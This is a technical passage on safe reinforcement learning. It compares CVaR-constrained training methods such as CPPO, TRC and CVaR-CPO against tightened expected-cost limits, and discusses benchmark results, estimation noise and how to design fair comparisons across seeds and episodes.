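Setting the cost limit to zero did not reduce the cost to zero. On Point Goal, every existing method that kept at least 70% of episodes safe earned a reward near or below zero, where a negative reward means that the robot tended to move away from its goal. In videos of Car Circle, CPO moved back and forth near the centre instead of circling. Results were better on the easier tasks, where FOCOPS on Car Circle and P3O on Swimmer combined good rewards with mostly safe episodes.

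Loosening the limit from zero to 15 helped some methods and hurt others. Wagner and colleagues scored these runs by "safe reward", which counts an episode's return as zero if the episode incurs any cost. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 1.0 to 8.3, although its share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%. TRPO-Lagrangian's safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8, and its share of safe episodes fell from 81% to 44%.

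This is a harsh test of tightening. The existing methods ran with default settings chosen for ordinary limits, including a multiplier that started at 0.001, while Wagner and colleagues tried several values of SB-TRPO's main setting. A limit of zero is also stricter than a CVaR target of 25, since a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would meet that target but count as 0% safe. The results are good evidence against setting d′ to zero, but they provide little evidence about limits of 5 or 10.

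### Different methods at the same limit

The choice of expected-cost method can matter as much as the choice of d′. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in a case study as "radical", with higher rewards and more violations, and P3O and PCPO as "conservative". All four had the same cost limit. Its benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives results after 10 million steps with a limit of 25:

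| Method | CarGoal1: reward | Cost | PointGoal1: reward | Cost | HalfCheetah: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.3 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 25.8 | 2,946 | 3.4 |
| P3O | −1.1 | 50.6 | 1.6 | 31.1 | 2,118 | 27.6 |
| CPO | 25.5 | 43.3 | 20.5 | 28.8 | 2,786 | 4.7 |
| PCPO | 21.6 | 38.4 | 18.6 | 23.0 | 1,678 | 19.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.0 | 26.8 | 18.5 | 23.0 | 2,885 | 9.0 |

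The methods differ greatly, but the labels don't match these figures well. P3O earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of the benchmark's 14 tasks, yet had a higher mean cost on 11 of them. The mismatch may be partly because the case study covers all of training on four tasks, while the table gives final results. The case study also discards data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could remove some of the high-cost episodes that a CVaR constraint is meant to limit.

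The ranking also does not carry over to other benchmarks. On the easiest level of a HASARD task that involves carrying weapons to a drop-off zone, P3O had higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian (8.6 against 7.5) and lower cost (41 against 52).

P3O is a weak baseline for a CVaR method on CarGoal1, because it failed the task and still incurred twice the permitted cost. TRPO-Lagrangian, with a reward of 27 and a mean cost close to the limit, is much harder to beat. The table also shows that the mean cost a method reaches can differ from d′, as CPO overshot its limit on CarGoal1 by 18 points. A value of d′ found for one method is therefore only a starting guess for another. It makes sense to run the pilot with two or three methods and to search for d′ with the one that earns the most reward while staying near its limit.

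## Training with a CVaR constraint and what it adds to the work

A CVaR constraint changes the training method, whereas a tightened expected-cost limit does not. Every update needs an estimate of the policy's tail cost and the direction to move the network's weights to lower it. CPPO gets both from the worst episodes in each batch. TRC computes them from the mean and spread of costs across all episodes, and CVaR-CPO trains a network to predict the distribution of costs.

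### CPPO: a penalty above a threshold

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, built CPPO by adding a CVaR constraint to PPO. The method rests on the minimum formula used earlier: CVaR is the smallest value of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α over all thresholds η, and the threshold that gives this minimum is the VaR. CPPO doesn't solve for η. It trains η as one more number, alongside the policy and the multiplier λ. Written for a cost limit d, the training objective is

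J_R − λ(η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α − d).

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the cost return C of each.
2. Compare the share of episodes above η with α. Raise η if the share is larger and lower it if the share is smaller, so that η settles near the VaR.
3. Update the policy to gain reward, with a penalty of (λ/α)(C − η) on each episode whose cost exceeds η. Cheaper episodes carry no penalty.
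4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above d, and otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

With α = 0.2 and η = 20, two of the erratic policy's episodes in the ten-episode example exceed the threshold, by 40 and 70. The estimated CVaR is therefore 20 + 110/(10 × 0.2) = 75, which matches the mean cost of those two episodes. Their penalties are 200λ and 350λ, and the other eight episodes have none. An ordinary Lagrangian method would penalise these two episodes by 60λ and 90λ, and would also penalise the five other episodes with nonzero cost.

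A threshold η that lags behind the policy can only make the constraint stricter, because any η other than the best one gives an estimate at or above the true CVaR. At η = 0, the erratic policy's estimate is 100 instead of 75. If η stayed at zero, the constraint would be mean/α ≤ d, which is the guaranteed expected-cost limit of αd. CPPO therefore improves on that tightened limit only if η reaches a useful level. The steps in η are proportional to λ, so η stops moving whenever λ is zero and may be outdated when the next violation occurs.

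The version of CPPO that Ying and colleagues published constrains reward and has no safety cost. It requires the mean reward return over the worst α share of episodes to be at least a bound β. They wanted a policy that still works when the robot's mass changes or its sensors are noisy. They proved that the loss of reward under such disturbances depends on the gap in expected return between the best and worst states, and chose CVaR as a less pessimistic target than the single worst state. Their experiments measured reward on five simulated locomotion tasks. A robot can earn high reward in every episode and still spend much of its time in hazard zones, so these results provide little evidence about cost limits. To use CPPO for safety costs, an implementer must replace the reward return in the constraint with −C, which gives the objective above.

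The bound β also changes during training. After each batch, Ying and colleagues reset it to the mean return of the worst K of the N episodes in the previous batch, with K/N larger than the tail fraction in the constraint. Averaging over a larger share of the worst episodes gives a higher mean return, so a policy that only repeats its previous tail performance usually fails the new constraint. This pushes the policy to keep improving but doesn't enforce a fixed requirement, so a designer with a cost limit of 25 must hold the limit constant instead.

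PPO-Lagrangian penalises each action according to its own cost advantage, whereas CPPO's pseudocode gives every action in a bad episode the same tail penalty, including those taken before anything went wrong. PPO's clipping applies to the reward term but not to the tail term. With α = 0.02, each point of excess cost is weighted by 50λ, so one very bad episode can dominate an update.

### TRC: two moments and a normal curve

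Kim and Oh avoid depending on a few bad episodes by estimating the mean and variance of the cost return from the whole batch. CPO already trains a cost critic V, a network that predicts the expected remaining cost from each state. TRC adds a second critic S, which predicts the expected *square* of the remaining cost.

The square can be learned one step at a time, just like the mean. If the current step costs c and the rest of the episode costs C′, the squared total is

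(c + γC′)² = c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′².

The first critic estimates the expected value of C′, and the second estimates that of C′². If J_S is the mean of the squared cost return over starting states, the variance is σ² = J_S − J_C², and the formula for a normal distribution gives CVaR ≈ J_C + kσ.

A trust-region update also needs to predict how CVaR will change under a candidate policy. TRC does this with two advantages, one for cost and one for squared cost. With r as the probability ratio from PPO, the predictions are

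J_C,new ≈ J_C + E[rA_C]/(1 − γ)

J_S,new ≈ J_S + E₂[rA_S]/(1 − γ²),

where E₂ discounts later states by γ² per step instead of γ, because squaring the return squares its discount factors. From there the update works like CPO's, with the same approximations, solver and recovery step. The only change is that the limit on predicted mean cost becomes

J_C,new + k√(J_S,new − J_C,new²) ≤ d.

Kim and Oh proved that, for normally distributed costs, the new policy's true CVaR is at most this prediction plus a term that grows with the largest difference between the two policies in any state. As in CPO, the program omits that term to avoid very small steps, so its constraint only approximates the one in the theorem.

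Anyone who reuses their settings should check the units. They write the limit on the discounted cost return as d/(1 − γ), so their d of 0.025 is roughly a limit per time step. With γ = 0.99, this would correspond to a limit of 2.5 on the discounted cost return.

The tail fraction α enters TRC only through k. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.02 raises k from 1.755 to 2.42 and requires no extra episodes. However, TRC does not measure the tail directly, so its estimate is only as accurate as the normal assumption.

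### How wrong the normal curve can be

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that a normal distribution fitted the costs of trained agents badly. The cost limit was about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on EcoAnt, where a four-legged robot has a limited battery, and about 5.0 above it on PointGoal, a navigation task. A normal distribution would predict violations in around one in a billion episodes on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The measured rates were 2 million and 30,000 times higher. These agents were trained with a different method from TRC, whose policies may have differently shaped cost distributions, but an error this large is a good reason not to report a violation probability calculated from a normal distribution.

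The error in CVaR can't be nearly as large. For a given mean and standard deviation, no distribution has a CVaR above mean + σ√(1/α − 1). At α = 0.02, that is 7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.42 in the normal formula. If the critics estimate both moments correctly, TRC can therefore understate the distance between the mean and the CVaR by a factor of at most 2.9, or 1.7 at α = 0.1, which is still enough for a policy that violates the constraint to appear to satisfy it.

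The same worst case gives a constraint that works for any distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that a random quantity lies t or more above its mean with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting t to the distance between the mean cost and the limit, and requiring the probability to be at most α, gives the Cantelli constraint:

mean + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ d.

It has the same form as TRC's constraint, with a larger multiplier on σ. A policy that meets it has a violation probability of at most α and also a CVaR of at most d. The ten-episode policies show what the two formulas do at α = 0.2, where the multipliers are 1.40 and 2:

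| Policy | True CVaR | Normal formula | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 75 | 60.4 | 77.8 |
| Steady | 25 | 24.4 | 26.3 |

Both formulas easily distinguish the erratic policy from the steady one. The normal formula understates the erratic policy's tail by about 15 points. The Cantelli bound is safe for both policies, but with d = 25 it rejects the steady policy, even though that policy's CVaR is exactly at the limit.

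Canary, the method built on this constraint, obtains the second moment (the mean squared cost) differently from TRC. It adds the cost accumulated so far, y, to the state, and gives each step of cost c an extra cost of c² + 2yc. Without discounting, these extra costs sum to the square of the episode's total cost. For example, three steps that cost 1 each have extra costs of 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9. The mean squared cost is therefore an ordinary expected cost that CPO can handle.

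When a constraint on the spread is written in this form, the first point of cost in an episode adds 1 to the square of the episode's total cost, while a point that follows 50 others adds 101. The agent therefore has much more to gain from leaving a hazard late in a bad episode than from avoiding a first brief contact. A tightened average limit counts both points equally.

Canary has to satisfy both a mean limit and a Cantelli constraint, because Cantelli's inequality applies only when the mean is below the limit. If no policy in the trust region meets the mean limit, the update reduces the mean. If the mean limit can be met but the Cantelli constraint cannot, the update tries to move closer to satisfying the Cantelli constraint. The update pursues reward only when both can be met.

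### CVaR-CPO: learned quantiles

A third option is to learn the shape of the cost distribution instead of using a formula that assumes it. *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*) presents such a method, CVaR-CPO, which combines an extended state, a trust-region update, and a cost critic that represents the distribution of costs.

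An ordinary cost critic outputs one number for each state, while a quantile critic outputs several cost levels, each with a given probability that the remaining cost stays below it. Averaging the highest levels gives an estimate of CVaR. With 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the top five represent the worst 10% of outcomes. Only one quantile would represent the worst 2%, so a small tail fraction needs more quantiles.

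Adding the accumulated cost to the state is useful because CVaR, unlike the mean, is not a sum of separate contributions from each step. The effect of further cost on CVaR depends on how much the episode has already accumulated. For example, two robots may be in the same position when one has incurred no cost and the other is about to enter the worst tenth of episodes. A policy must treat them alike unless its input includes the accumulated cost, which allows it to become more careful as that cost rises.

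For the update, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the difference in CVaR-related performance between two policies, and they use it as CPO uses its bound on mean cost. They then apply the Lagrangian method to the constrained problem to find the best step. Here the method solves for a single update and doesn't require a slowly rising multiplier like CPPO's.

Learning quantiles removes the need to assume a normal distribution, but training the critic still requires examples of bad episodes. The critic retains what it learned from earlier batches, so its estimates draw on more data than the current batch. However, those batches came from earlier policies, whose tails may differ from the current policy's.

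### How few episodes the tail contains

A batch of 30 episodes has only three in its worst tenth. At α = 0.02, it contains 0.6 tail episodes on average, and about 55% of such batches contain none. If η is at the right level, more than half of CPPO's updates therefore have no tail penalty, and when a bad episode does occur, the penalty is very large. Averaging three tail episodes per batch at α = 0.02 would take 150 episodes, or 150,000 steps if each episode lasts 1,000.

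The September 2026 version of *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* puts this in general terms through relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. At a relative variance of 1, the typical error is as large as the quantity itself. For a batch of N episodes, the results are:

| What the constraint limits | Episodes that carry information | Relative variance, in order of magnitude |
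|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | Those above the limit, a share p | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | The worst share α | 1/(αN) |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | Those with any cost, a share f | 1/(fN) |
| Mean only | Those with any cost, a share f | 1/(fN) |

The last row, derived in the appendix, applies to a tightened expected-cost limit. If nearly every episode has some cost, the CVaR estimate gets noisier as α shrinks, while the estimate of the mean still uses the whole batch.

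Under a CVaR constraint, the gradient used to update the policy has a relative variance of at least (1 − α)/(αN), whatever the policy. With N = 30 episodes, this minimum is 0.3 at α = 0.1 and 1.6 at α = 0.02, so at α = 0.02 the noise in the gradient exceeds the signal even in the best case. Reducing the minimum to 0.1 would take 90 episodes at α = 0.1 and 490 at α = 0.02.

These orders of magnitude leave out constants that depend on how unequal the costs are. For the erratic policy, the mean has an advantage of about 2 to 1, because the relative variance for a single episode is 2.1 for the cost and 4.4 for the excess above η. Counting episodes alone would give 3.5 to 1, since seven of ten have a cost and two lie in the tail. The advantage is smaller than that because the seven costs vary more, in relative terms, than the two excesses of 40 and 70.

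The proof assumes that episodes are independent, costs are never negative, and the estimates are unbiased averages over the batch, computed without a critic. It also assumes that the probability of a cost exactly equal to the VaR is zero, that the episodes that carry information don't become ever more unequal as α shrinks, and that the effects of the two moments in the Cantelli constraint don't cancel. The last assumption is that the gap between the constrained quantity and its limit stays in proportion to the part of it that comes from the sample.

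This last assumption fails in two situations that matter in practice. The first is when a policy is exactly at its limit, where constrained training often ends up. The gap is then zero and the relative variance of the constraint value is infinite for every method, so it can't be used to compare them. The second is when costs have a maximum, as they do in any episode of fixed length. As α shrinks, the worst episodes all come close to that maximum, and a few of them may be enough to estimate the CVaR accurately. In both situations, the minimum above still applies to the gradient.

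A critic could in principle reduce the noise because it draws on more than one batch, but measurements on IcyLake, a small grid world where an agent incurs a cost on every icy tile, suggest that it doesn't remove the problem. Even with critics, the relative variance of CVaR-CPO's constraint grew as α fell, while that of the Cantelli constraint stayed flat. Kim and Oh also suspect that noisy CVaR estimates made CPPO unstable in their experiments, although they didn't test this separately.

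The mean loses its advantage when costs are rare. If at most a share α of episodes have any cost, as in the crash example with rare crashes, the mean and CVaR estimates depend on the same episodes. Tightening the limit can also make costs rare. When Wagner and colleagues trained CPO on Point Goal with a limit of zero, only 14% of episodes had any cost. In a batch of 30, that is about four episodes, hardly more than the three in the worst tenth. The statistical case for a tightened limit is strongest when the tail fraction is small and most episodes still have some cost.

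### A wrapper for PPO that limits costly steps

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to add a CVaR constraint without changing PPO's update. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures, including CVaR, that can be written as an optimisation over one extra number t. The paper's CVaR covers the worst *time steps*, pooled across all episodes with less weight on later steps, whereas the CVaR in CPPO, TRC and CVaR-CPO covers the worst episodes.

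Lee and colleagues write the method in terms of rewards. Translated into costs, it replaces the cost c of each step with

t + max(c − t, 0)/α.

The mean of this modified cost, at the best value of t, is the CVaR of the cost per step. When t and the multipliers are fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, which unmodified PPO can solve. An outer procedure adjusts t and the multipliers. The designer can combine different kinds of constraints, for example one on the average reward and one on the CVaR of the cost.

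Lee and colleagues proved that the method's penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one if, for a range of t around the best one, some policy meets the constraints with a margin. With a neural-network policy, a small gap remains between the two values. They argue that no comparable result exists for earlier methods that constrain the CVaR of whole episodes. The threshold t is also easier to initialise than CPPO's η, because the best t always lies between the lowest and highest reward of a single step.

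Per-step CVaR, though, doesn't capture whether costs are concentrated in a few bad episodes. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps and every step in a hazard zone costs 1. The erratic and steady policies each spend 200 of their 10,000 steps in hazards. Ignoring discounting, both have a per-step CVaR of 0.2 at α = 0.1, since the worst tenth of steps includes all 200, even though 150 of the erratic policy's hazard steps fall in just two episodes. In general, when each step costs either 0 or 1, the per-step CVaR is the share of costly steps divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, limiting it is the same as tightening the expected-cost limit.

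The wrapper becomes useful when step costs vary in severity, such as the force of a collision or the amount by which a robot exceeds a speed limit. A per-step CVaR constraint can then discourage severe steps that many mild ones would offset in an average. It still doesn't distinguish severe steps in the same episode from severe steps spread across several.

### The extra settings

All of these methods need a tail fraction and a limit, which should follow from the safety requirement. The rest of the list is specific to the method:

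| Method | Extra quantities to learn | Extra settings beyond an expected-cost method |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO | Threshold η | Starting value and step size of η; multiplier settings that suit a penalty scaled by 1/α; a cap on that penalty; in the original, the share K/N that sets β |
| TRC | Second-moment critic | Learning rate and advantage settings for that critic; a safeguard for when the estimated variance comes out negative |
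| CVaR-CPO | Distribution of costs | Number of quantiles; size and learning rate of the critic; form of the extended state |
| Certainty-equivalent wrapper | Threshold t for each constraint | Starting value and step size of t; how often to adjust t and the multipliers |
| Tightened limit | None | The value of d′ |

TRC needs the safeguard because two separately trained critics can produce a mean square that is smaller than the squared mean. CPPO and CVaR-CPO may also need a larger batch, and the smaller the tail fraction, the larger the batch must be.

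Judging by the tuning record in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, CPPO has the most sensitive settings. It was the only method in that study tuned by search, because its multiplier settings had no established defaults. The implementation added a proportional gain, which makes the penalty react to the current violation, as in the PID method of Stooke and colleagues. The search began with 12 combinations per task, with two seeds each on EcoAnt and PointGoal (24 runs per task) and five on IcyLake (60 runs). It was then extended to higher gains on EcoAnt and PointGoal. The selected gain was 15 on IcyLake, 60 on PointGoal and 600 on EcoAnt, so a value that suits one task is a poor guess for another.

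By comparison, the earlier examples of a search for d′ took 15 to 25 runs. This is somewhat unfair to CPPO, since PPO-Lagrangian also has a multiplier to tune, but it shows that a CVaR constraint does not necessarily take fewer runs just because d is known in advance.

The trust-region designs look easier to set up. In the same study, CVaR-CPO and Canary used CPO's standard trust region of 0.01 without a search for better settings, which may exist. TRC is also similar to CPO and mainly adds one more critic.

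Even a well-tuned CVaR method may need a search over its limit. If TRC estimates a CVaR of 24 but the CVaR measured on fresh episodes is 32, the designer has to lower the limit in the program and train again, as with d′. The search should start closer to a limit that works than it would with d′, because the method already accounts for the spread of costs. How many training runs that saves depends on the accuracy of the method's tail estimate.

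## Designing a comparison that separates tail control from caution

To tell whether a CVaR constraint controls the tail or only makes an agent more cautious, an experimenter has to tune the constraint and a tightened expected-cost limit until both produce the same measured CVaR, then compare the rewards.

### Reward at equal CVaR

The test has five steps:

1. Train each method at several limits, from loose to strict, with several random seeds at each limit.
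2. Run every finished policy on fresh episodes and record the reward and cost return of each episode.
3. Calculate the mean reward, the mean cost and the CVaR directly from the recorded episodes.
4. Plot reward against CVaR, with one curve per method.
5. Read the reward off each curve at the target CVaR, interpolating between neighbouring limits.

If the two curves of reward against CVaR coincide, tightening the expected-cost limit gives the same trade-off as the CVaR constraint. If the CVaR-constrained curve is higher, the constraint gives more reward at the same CVaR than tightening can. If it is lower, that suggests a training problem, since in theory the CVaR constraint gives at least as much reward at any given CVaR. If one method's runs all have a CVaR below 30 and the other's are all above 60, the methods can't be compared until agents are trained at more limits.

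Tetteh and Fleming ask a similar question the other way round. They look for a policy that keeps CVaR within the limit and has a return comparable to that of a policy with a worse tail. They call this tail control at "held return". They set no numerical tolerance for "comparable", so a plot of the whole curve is easier to judge.

The experimenter can also compare a CVaR-constrained policy with one trained under a tightened expected-cost limit when both have the same mean cost, say 10, by plotting the share of episodes above each cost level. If the two curves coincide, the CVaR constraint has reduced cost without changing how it is spread over episodes. This comparison helps to explain a result but can't settle which method is better, because a policy can have a shorter tail at the same mean cost and earn much less reward.

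### A worked comparison

The numbers below are invented. One robot works on an open floor, where careful driving reduces all costs together. The other can choose between a road with frequent scrapes and a road with rare collisions. In both cases α = 0.1 and the target CVaR is 25.

| Constraint and limit | Open floor: mean | CVaR | Reward | Two roads: mean | CVaR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
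| Average, 25 | 24 | 70 | 20 | 24 | 110 | 20 |
| Average, 10 | 10 | 32 | 15.5 | 10 | 65 | 14 |
| Average, 4 | 4 | 13 | 10.5 | 4 | 23 | 7 |
| CVaR, 50 | 16 | 48 | 17.4 | 17 | 49 | 16 |
| CVaR, 25 | 8 | 25 | 13.8 | 12 | 25 | 13 |
| CVaR, 12 | 4 | 12 | 10.3 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

A study that gave both methods the same limit of 25 would report similar success for the CVaR constraint on the open floor and on the two roads. On the open floor, the constraint lowers CVaR from 70 to 25 and reward from 20 to 13.8. On the two roads, it lowers CVaR from 110 to 25 and reward from 20 to 13.

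The CVaR method's first success disappears when the methods are compared at the same CVaR. On the open floor, interpolating between the results for average-cost limits of 10 and 4 gives a reward of 13.7 at a CVaR of 25, practically the same as the CVaR method's 13.8. At a mean cost of 8, the tails are also close, with a CVaR of about 26 on the average-limit curve and 25 for the CVaR method.

In the two-road example, the CVaR method still has the advantage, earning 13 at a CVaR of 25, while the average-limit curve earns only 7.3. The CVaR method's mean cost is 12. At that same mean cost, the average-limit curve has a CVaR of about 71, so the CVaR method has reduced the tail cost without lowering the mean.

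Interpolation also adds some error. On the open floor, the nearest runs have CVaRs of 13 and 32. If reward levels off as the limit loosens, a straight line between them will lie slightly below the true curve, which favours the CVaR method a little. One more run with d′ = 8 would check this.

### Four confounds

Published CVaR methods often differ from their baselines in more than the constraint. TRC combines a CVaR constraint with a trust-region update, so if it beats a Lagrangian method with an average limit, either difference could be the reason. Kim and Oh's later paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), nonetheless attributes TRC's advantage over expected-cost methods to CVaR. Only a comparison with CPO, which uses nearly the same update, can support that claim. The optimizer can matter by itself, since Stooke and colleagues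 improved cost performance under the same kind of average limit by changing only the rule for updating the multiplier.

The two methods can also differ in code and training time. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) covers differences in code, which an experimenter can avoid by taking both methods from one codebase. Tetteh and Fleming trained their full method on HalfCheetah for half as many steps as its simplified variants, so they warn against comparing the returns.

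Tuning one method more than the other can make it look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose every setting of both methods has the same true performance, and each measured score has random error of the same size. The best of 12 settings will then score about 1.6 standard errors above its true performance on average, and the best of three only about 0.8. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this maximization bias. They recommend testing the same number of settings for each method, then running the chosen setting again on new seeds and reporting only those runs.

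They also show that an untuned baseline can mislead. On Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the standard algorithm DQN looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm when run with settings from another task, but retuning it for the game greatly improved its performance. In safe reinforcement learning, the multiplier's learning rate also needs tuning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to it. A rate that suits a limit on average cost may not suit a CVaR limit, because CVaR violations are numerically larger.

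The sweep over limits traces the curve and should not count as tuning, so the experimenter should show every point. Picking the best limit afterwards would bring back the maximization bias.

A third problem is that Kim and Oh calculate CVaR by putting the mean and variance of the violations into the normal formula, instead of averaging the worst observed episodes. As the ten-episode policies showed, the formula understates an erratic policy's tail far more than a steady one's, so two methods matched on it can still have different tails. The measure also favors TRC, which is trained to limit the same quantity. Tetteh and Fleming used a better test for WCSAC, an earlier CVaR method, which they trained with a normal formula but judged on the observed costs of 100 episodes.

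Finally, some studies combine reward and safety in one score, which fixes the trade-off between them. Kim and Oh divide an episode's reward by one plus its number of violations. A policy with a reward of 6 and no violations scores 6, while one with a reward of 20 and four violations scores 4. The reward must double to offset the first violation but rise only about 5% to offset the 21st, a trade-off few designers would choose for a limit of 25.

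The score can also favour a long tail. Suppose the erratic and steady policies both earn 10 in every episode and each point of cost is one violation. If the experimenter calculates the score for each episode and then averages, the erratic policy gets 3.6 and the steady one 0.5, because three perfect episodes outweigh two terrible ones. If the experimenter averages reward and violations first, both get 0.48, so neither method penalises the erratic policy for its bad episodes.

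### One program, two constraints

The cleanest design uses the same optimizer, networks and training budget for both methods and changes only the constraint. CVaR methods for whole episodes make this easier because they include the limit on average cost as a special case. At α = 1, the worst share of episodes is all of them, so CVaR equals the mean.

- In TRC, the factor k falls to zero as α approaches 1. The constraint becomes CPO's limit on mean cost, and the second critic has no effect.
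- In CPPO, setting α = 1 and holding η at zero turns the penalty into an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on the mean. This is a cleaner rival than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, which also differs from CPPO in penalising actions individually.
- In a method with a quantile critic, averaging all the quantiles instead of the highest few gives the mean.

The experimenter then runs the program at α = 0.1 over a range of CVaR limits and at α = 1 over a range of tightened average limits, trying the same number of multiplier settings for each value of α.

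Tetteh and Fleming came close to this design in an ablation of their method. One variant averaged all 16 predicted cost quantiles instead of the four highest and kept everything else the same, including a fixed multiplier for each task. But the ablation gives only one point per method rather than a curve. On Hopper, both versions had a CVaR of about 1 or less, far below the limit of 25, so the ablation shows little about policies near the limit.

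A designer who only wants to know which software to use also needs the strongest expected-cost method for the task as a baseline. Comparing the clean pair shows whether the constraint helped, but both methods could still perform worse than a well-tuned TRPO-Lagrangian.

Both methods also have to be evaluated the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which the algorithm CURL had appeared to beat the older DER. The CURL results used the maximum score over several evaluations, while most others used the score at the end of training. With CURL's protocol, DER scored far above CURL. For a safety comparison, before seeing the results, the experimenter should choose the checkpoints and decide whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the average one. Using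 the same starting layouts for every policy also removes some noise.

### What 100 episodes can show

An evaluation of 100 episodes with α = 0.1 estimates CVaR from only the ten most costly. That can be very little data, as with Policy B from the earlier three-policy example, which costs 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Its true CVaR is 50, and an evaluation that happened to include exactly five costly episodes would also measure 50.

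A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the recorded data. It draws 100 episodes with replacement from the recorded 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the CVaR of the new set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the CVaR values form the interval. For policy B, the number of costly episodes in a new set ranges from 1 to 10 within that middle 95%, so the interval for CVaR runs from 10 to 100. With 1,000 episodes, 50 of them costly, it would run from about 37 to 64.

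CVaR is easier to estimate when costs are smoother. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of max(C − VaR, 0), divided by α√N. For exponential costs with a CVaR of 25, the standard error is 3.3 at N = 100, which gives a 95% interval from about 18.5 to 31.5. A policy with a true CVaR of 28 would pass a test against a limit of 25 about one time in five.

The bootstrap can't account for rare, high-cost episodes that are missing from the sample. Suppose a robot spends one episode in a hundred entirely inside a hazard zone, at a cost of 1,000, and avoids hazards in the rest. Its CVaR is 100, four times the limit. But 37% of 100-episode evaluations would contain no such episode, and would give a CVaR of 0 with a bootstrap interval from 0 to 0.

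*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives error bounds for VaR that hold for any tail, but its bounds for CVaR require a tail that isn't heavy. This isn't a problem for costs that count hazard steps in an episode of fixed length, because they have a maximum. For such bounded costs, *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (2019) proves a bound in which halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. Costs such as collision force may have no clear maximum, so a single episode can dominate the estimate.

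To have an 80% chance of detecting a CVaR difference of 10 points at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 170 episodes from each of two policies with exponential costs near the limit. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 680 episodes per policy. If both policies have costs like B's, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 7,400 episodes per policy.

### Why seeds matter more than episodes

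Running more evaluation episodes only makes the comparison between two particular policies more precise. A claim about the training methods must also account for variation between training runs, which can be large. Across five seeds on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, Tetteh and Fleming's method had an average CVaR of 10.7 with a standard deviation of 10.1. Four of the policies were within the limit, and the fifth exceeded it, with a CVaR of 28.3.

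The table shows roughly how many seeds each method needs for the same 80% chance, again assuming exponential costs and a CVaR near 25.

| Standard deviation of true CVaR between seeds | Difference to detect | Seeds, with 100 episodes each | Seeds, with 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 71 | 65 |

Evaluating each policy on 1,000 episodes instead of 100 reduces the number of seeds needed by only a few. Evaluation takes much less compute than training, though, so 1,000 episodes is still a sensible choice, mainly because it can reveal disasters that might not appear in 100.

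Few studies use this many seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs are common in deep reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) averaged over three seeds and evaluated 100 episodes after training. It used the same cost limit for a CVaR method and the expected-cost methods compared with it. It reported the CVaR of the worst half of episodes, which is easier to estimate than that of the worst tenth but includes much milder episodes.

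Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and find that even 30 can be too few when performance is heavily skewed. In one of their tests, about 5% of DQN's runs failed badly, so a sample of ten runs had a 60% chance of missing all of these failures.

By this standard, the PointGoal2 evidence that mean cost and CVaR can move in opposite directions is weaker than it first looked. PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR was 178 points lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, although its mean cost was higher. With three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 85, and a 95% interval includes zero.

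For the full test, the bootstrap should resample seeds as well as episodes. At each limit, it draws training runs with replacement, then episodes within each run. It then rebuilds both curves and records the difference between their rewards at the target CVaR. The experimenter should report the interval for this difference, since two methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. The interval still needs caution, because Agarwal and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow with three runs, and *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, describes the same tendency more generally.

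In a safety study, plotting every seed is better than reporting the interquartile mean, a popular summary for noisy results that drops the best and worst quarters of scores before averaging. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it, and it works well for summarising many tasks of very different difficulty. Across the seeds of one task, however, it can remove the failed runs, as Patterson and colleagues point out. Those runs matter most in a study of rare disasters.

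The seeds can be spread across several pairs of limits, because runs at neighbouring limits help to estimate the same curve. A smaller gap requires a more precise curve. In the invented example, an error of 6.5 points in the average-limit method's CVaR would shift its matched reward by about 1.1 on the two roads, where the gap is 5.7, and by about 1.7 on the open floor, where the gap is only 0.1. A study of that size could therefore rule out a large benefit from the CVaR constraint on the open floor, but not a benefit of one point.

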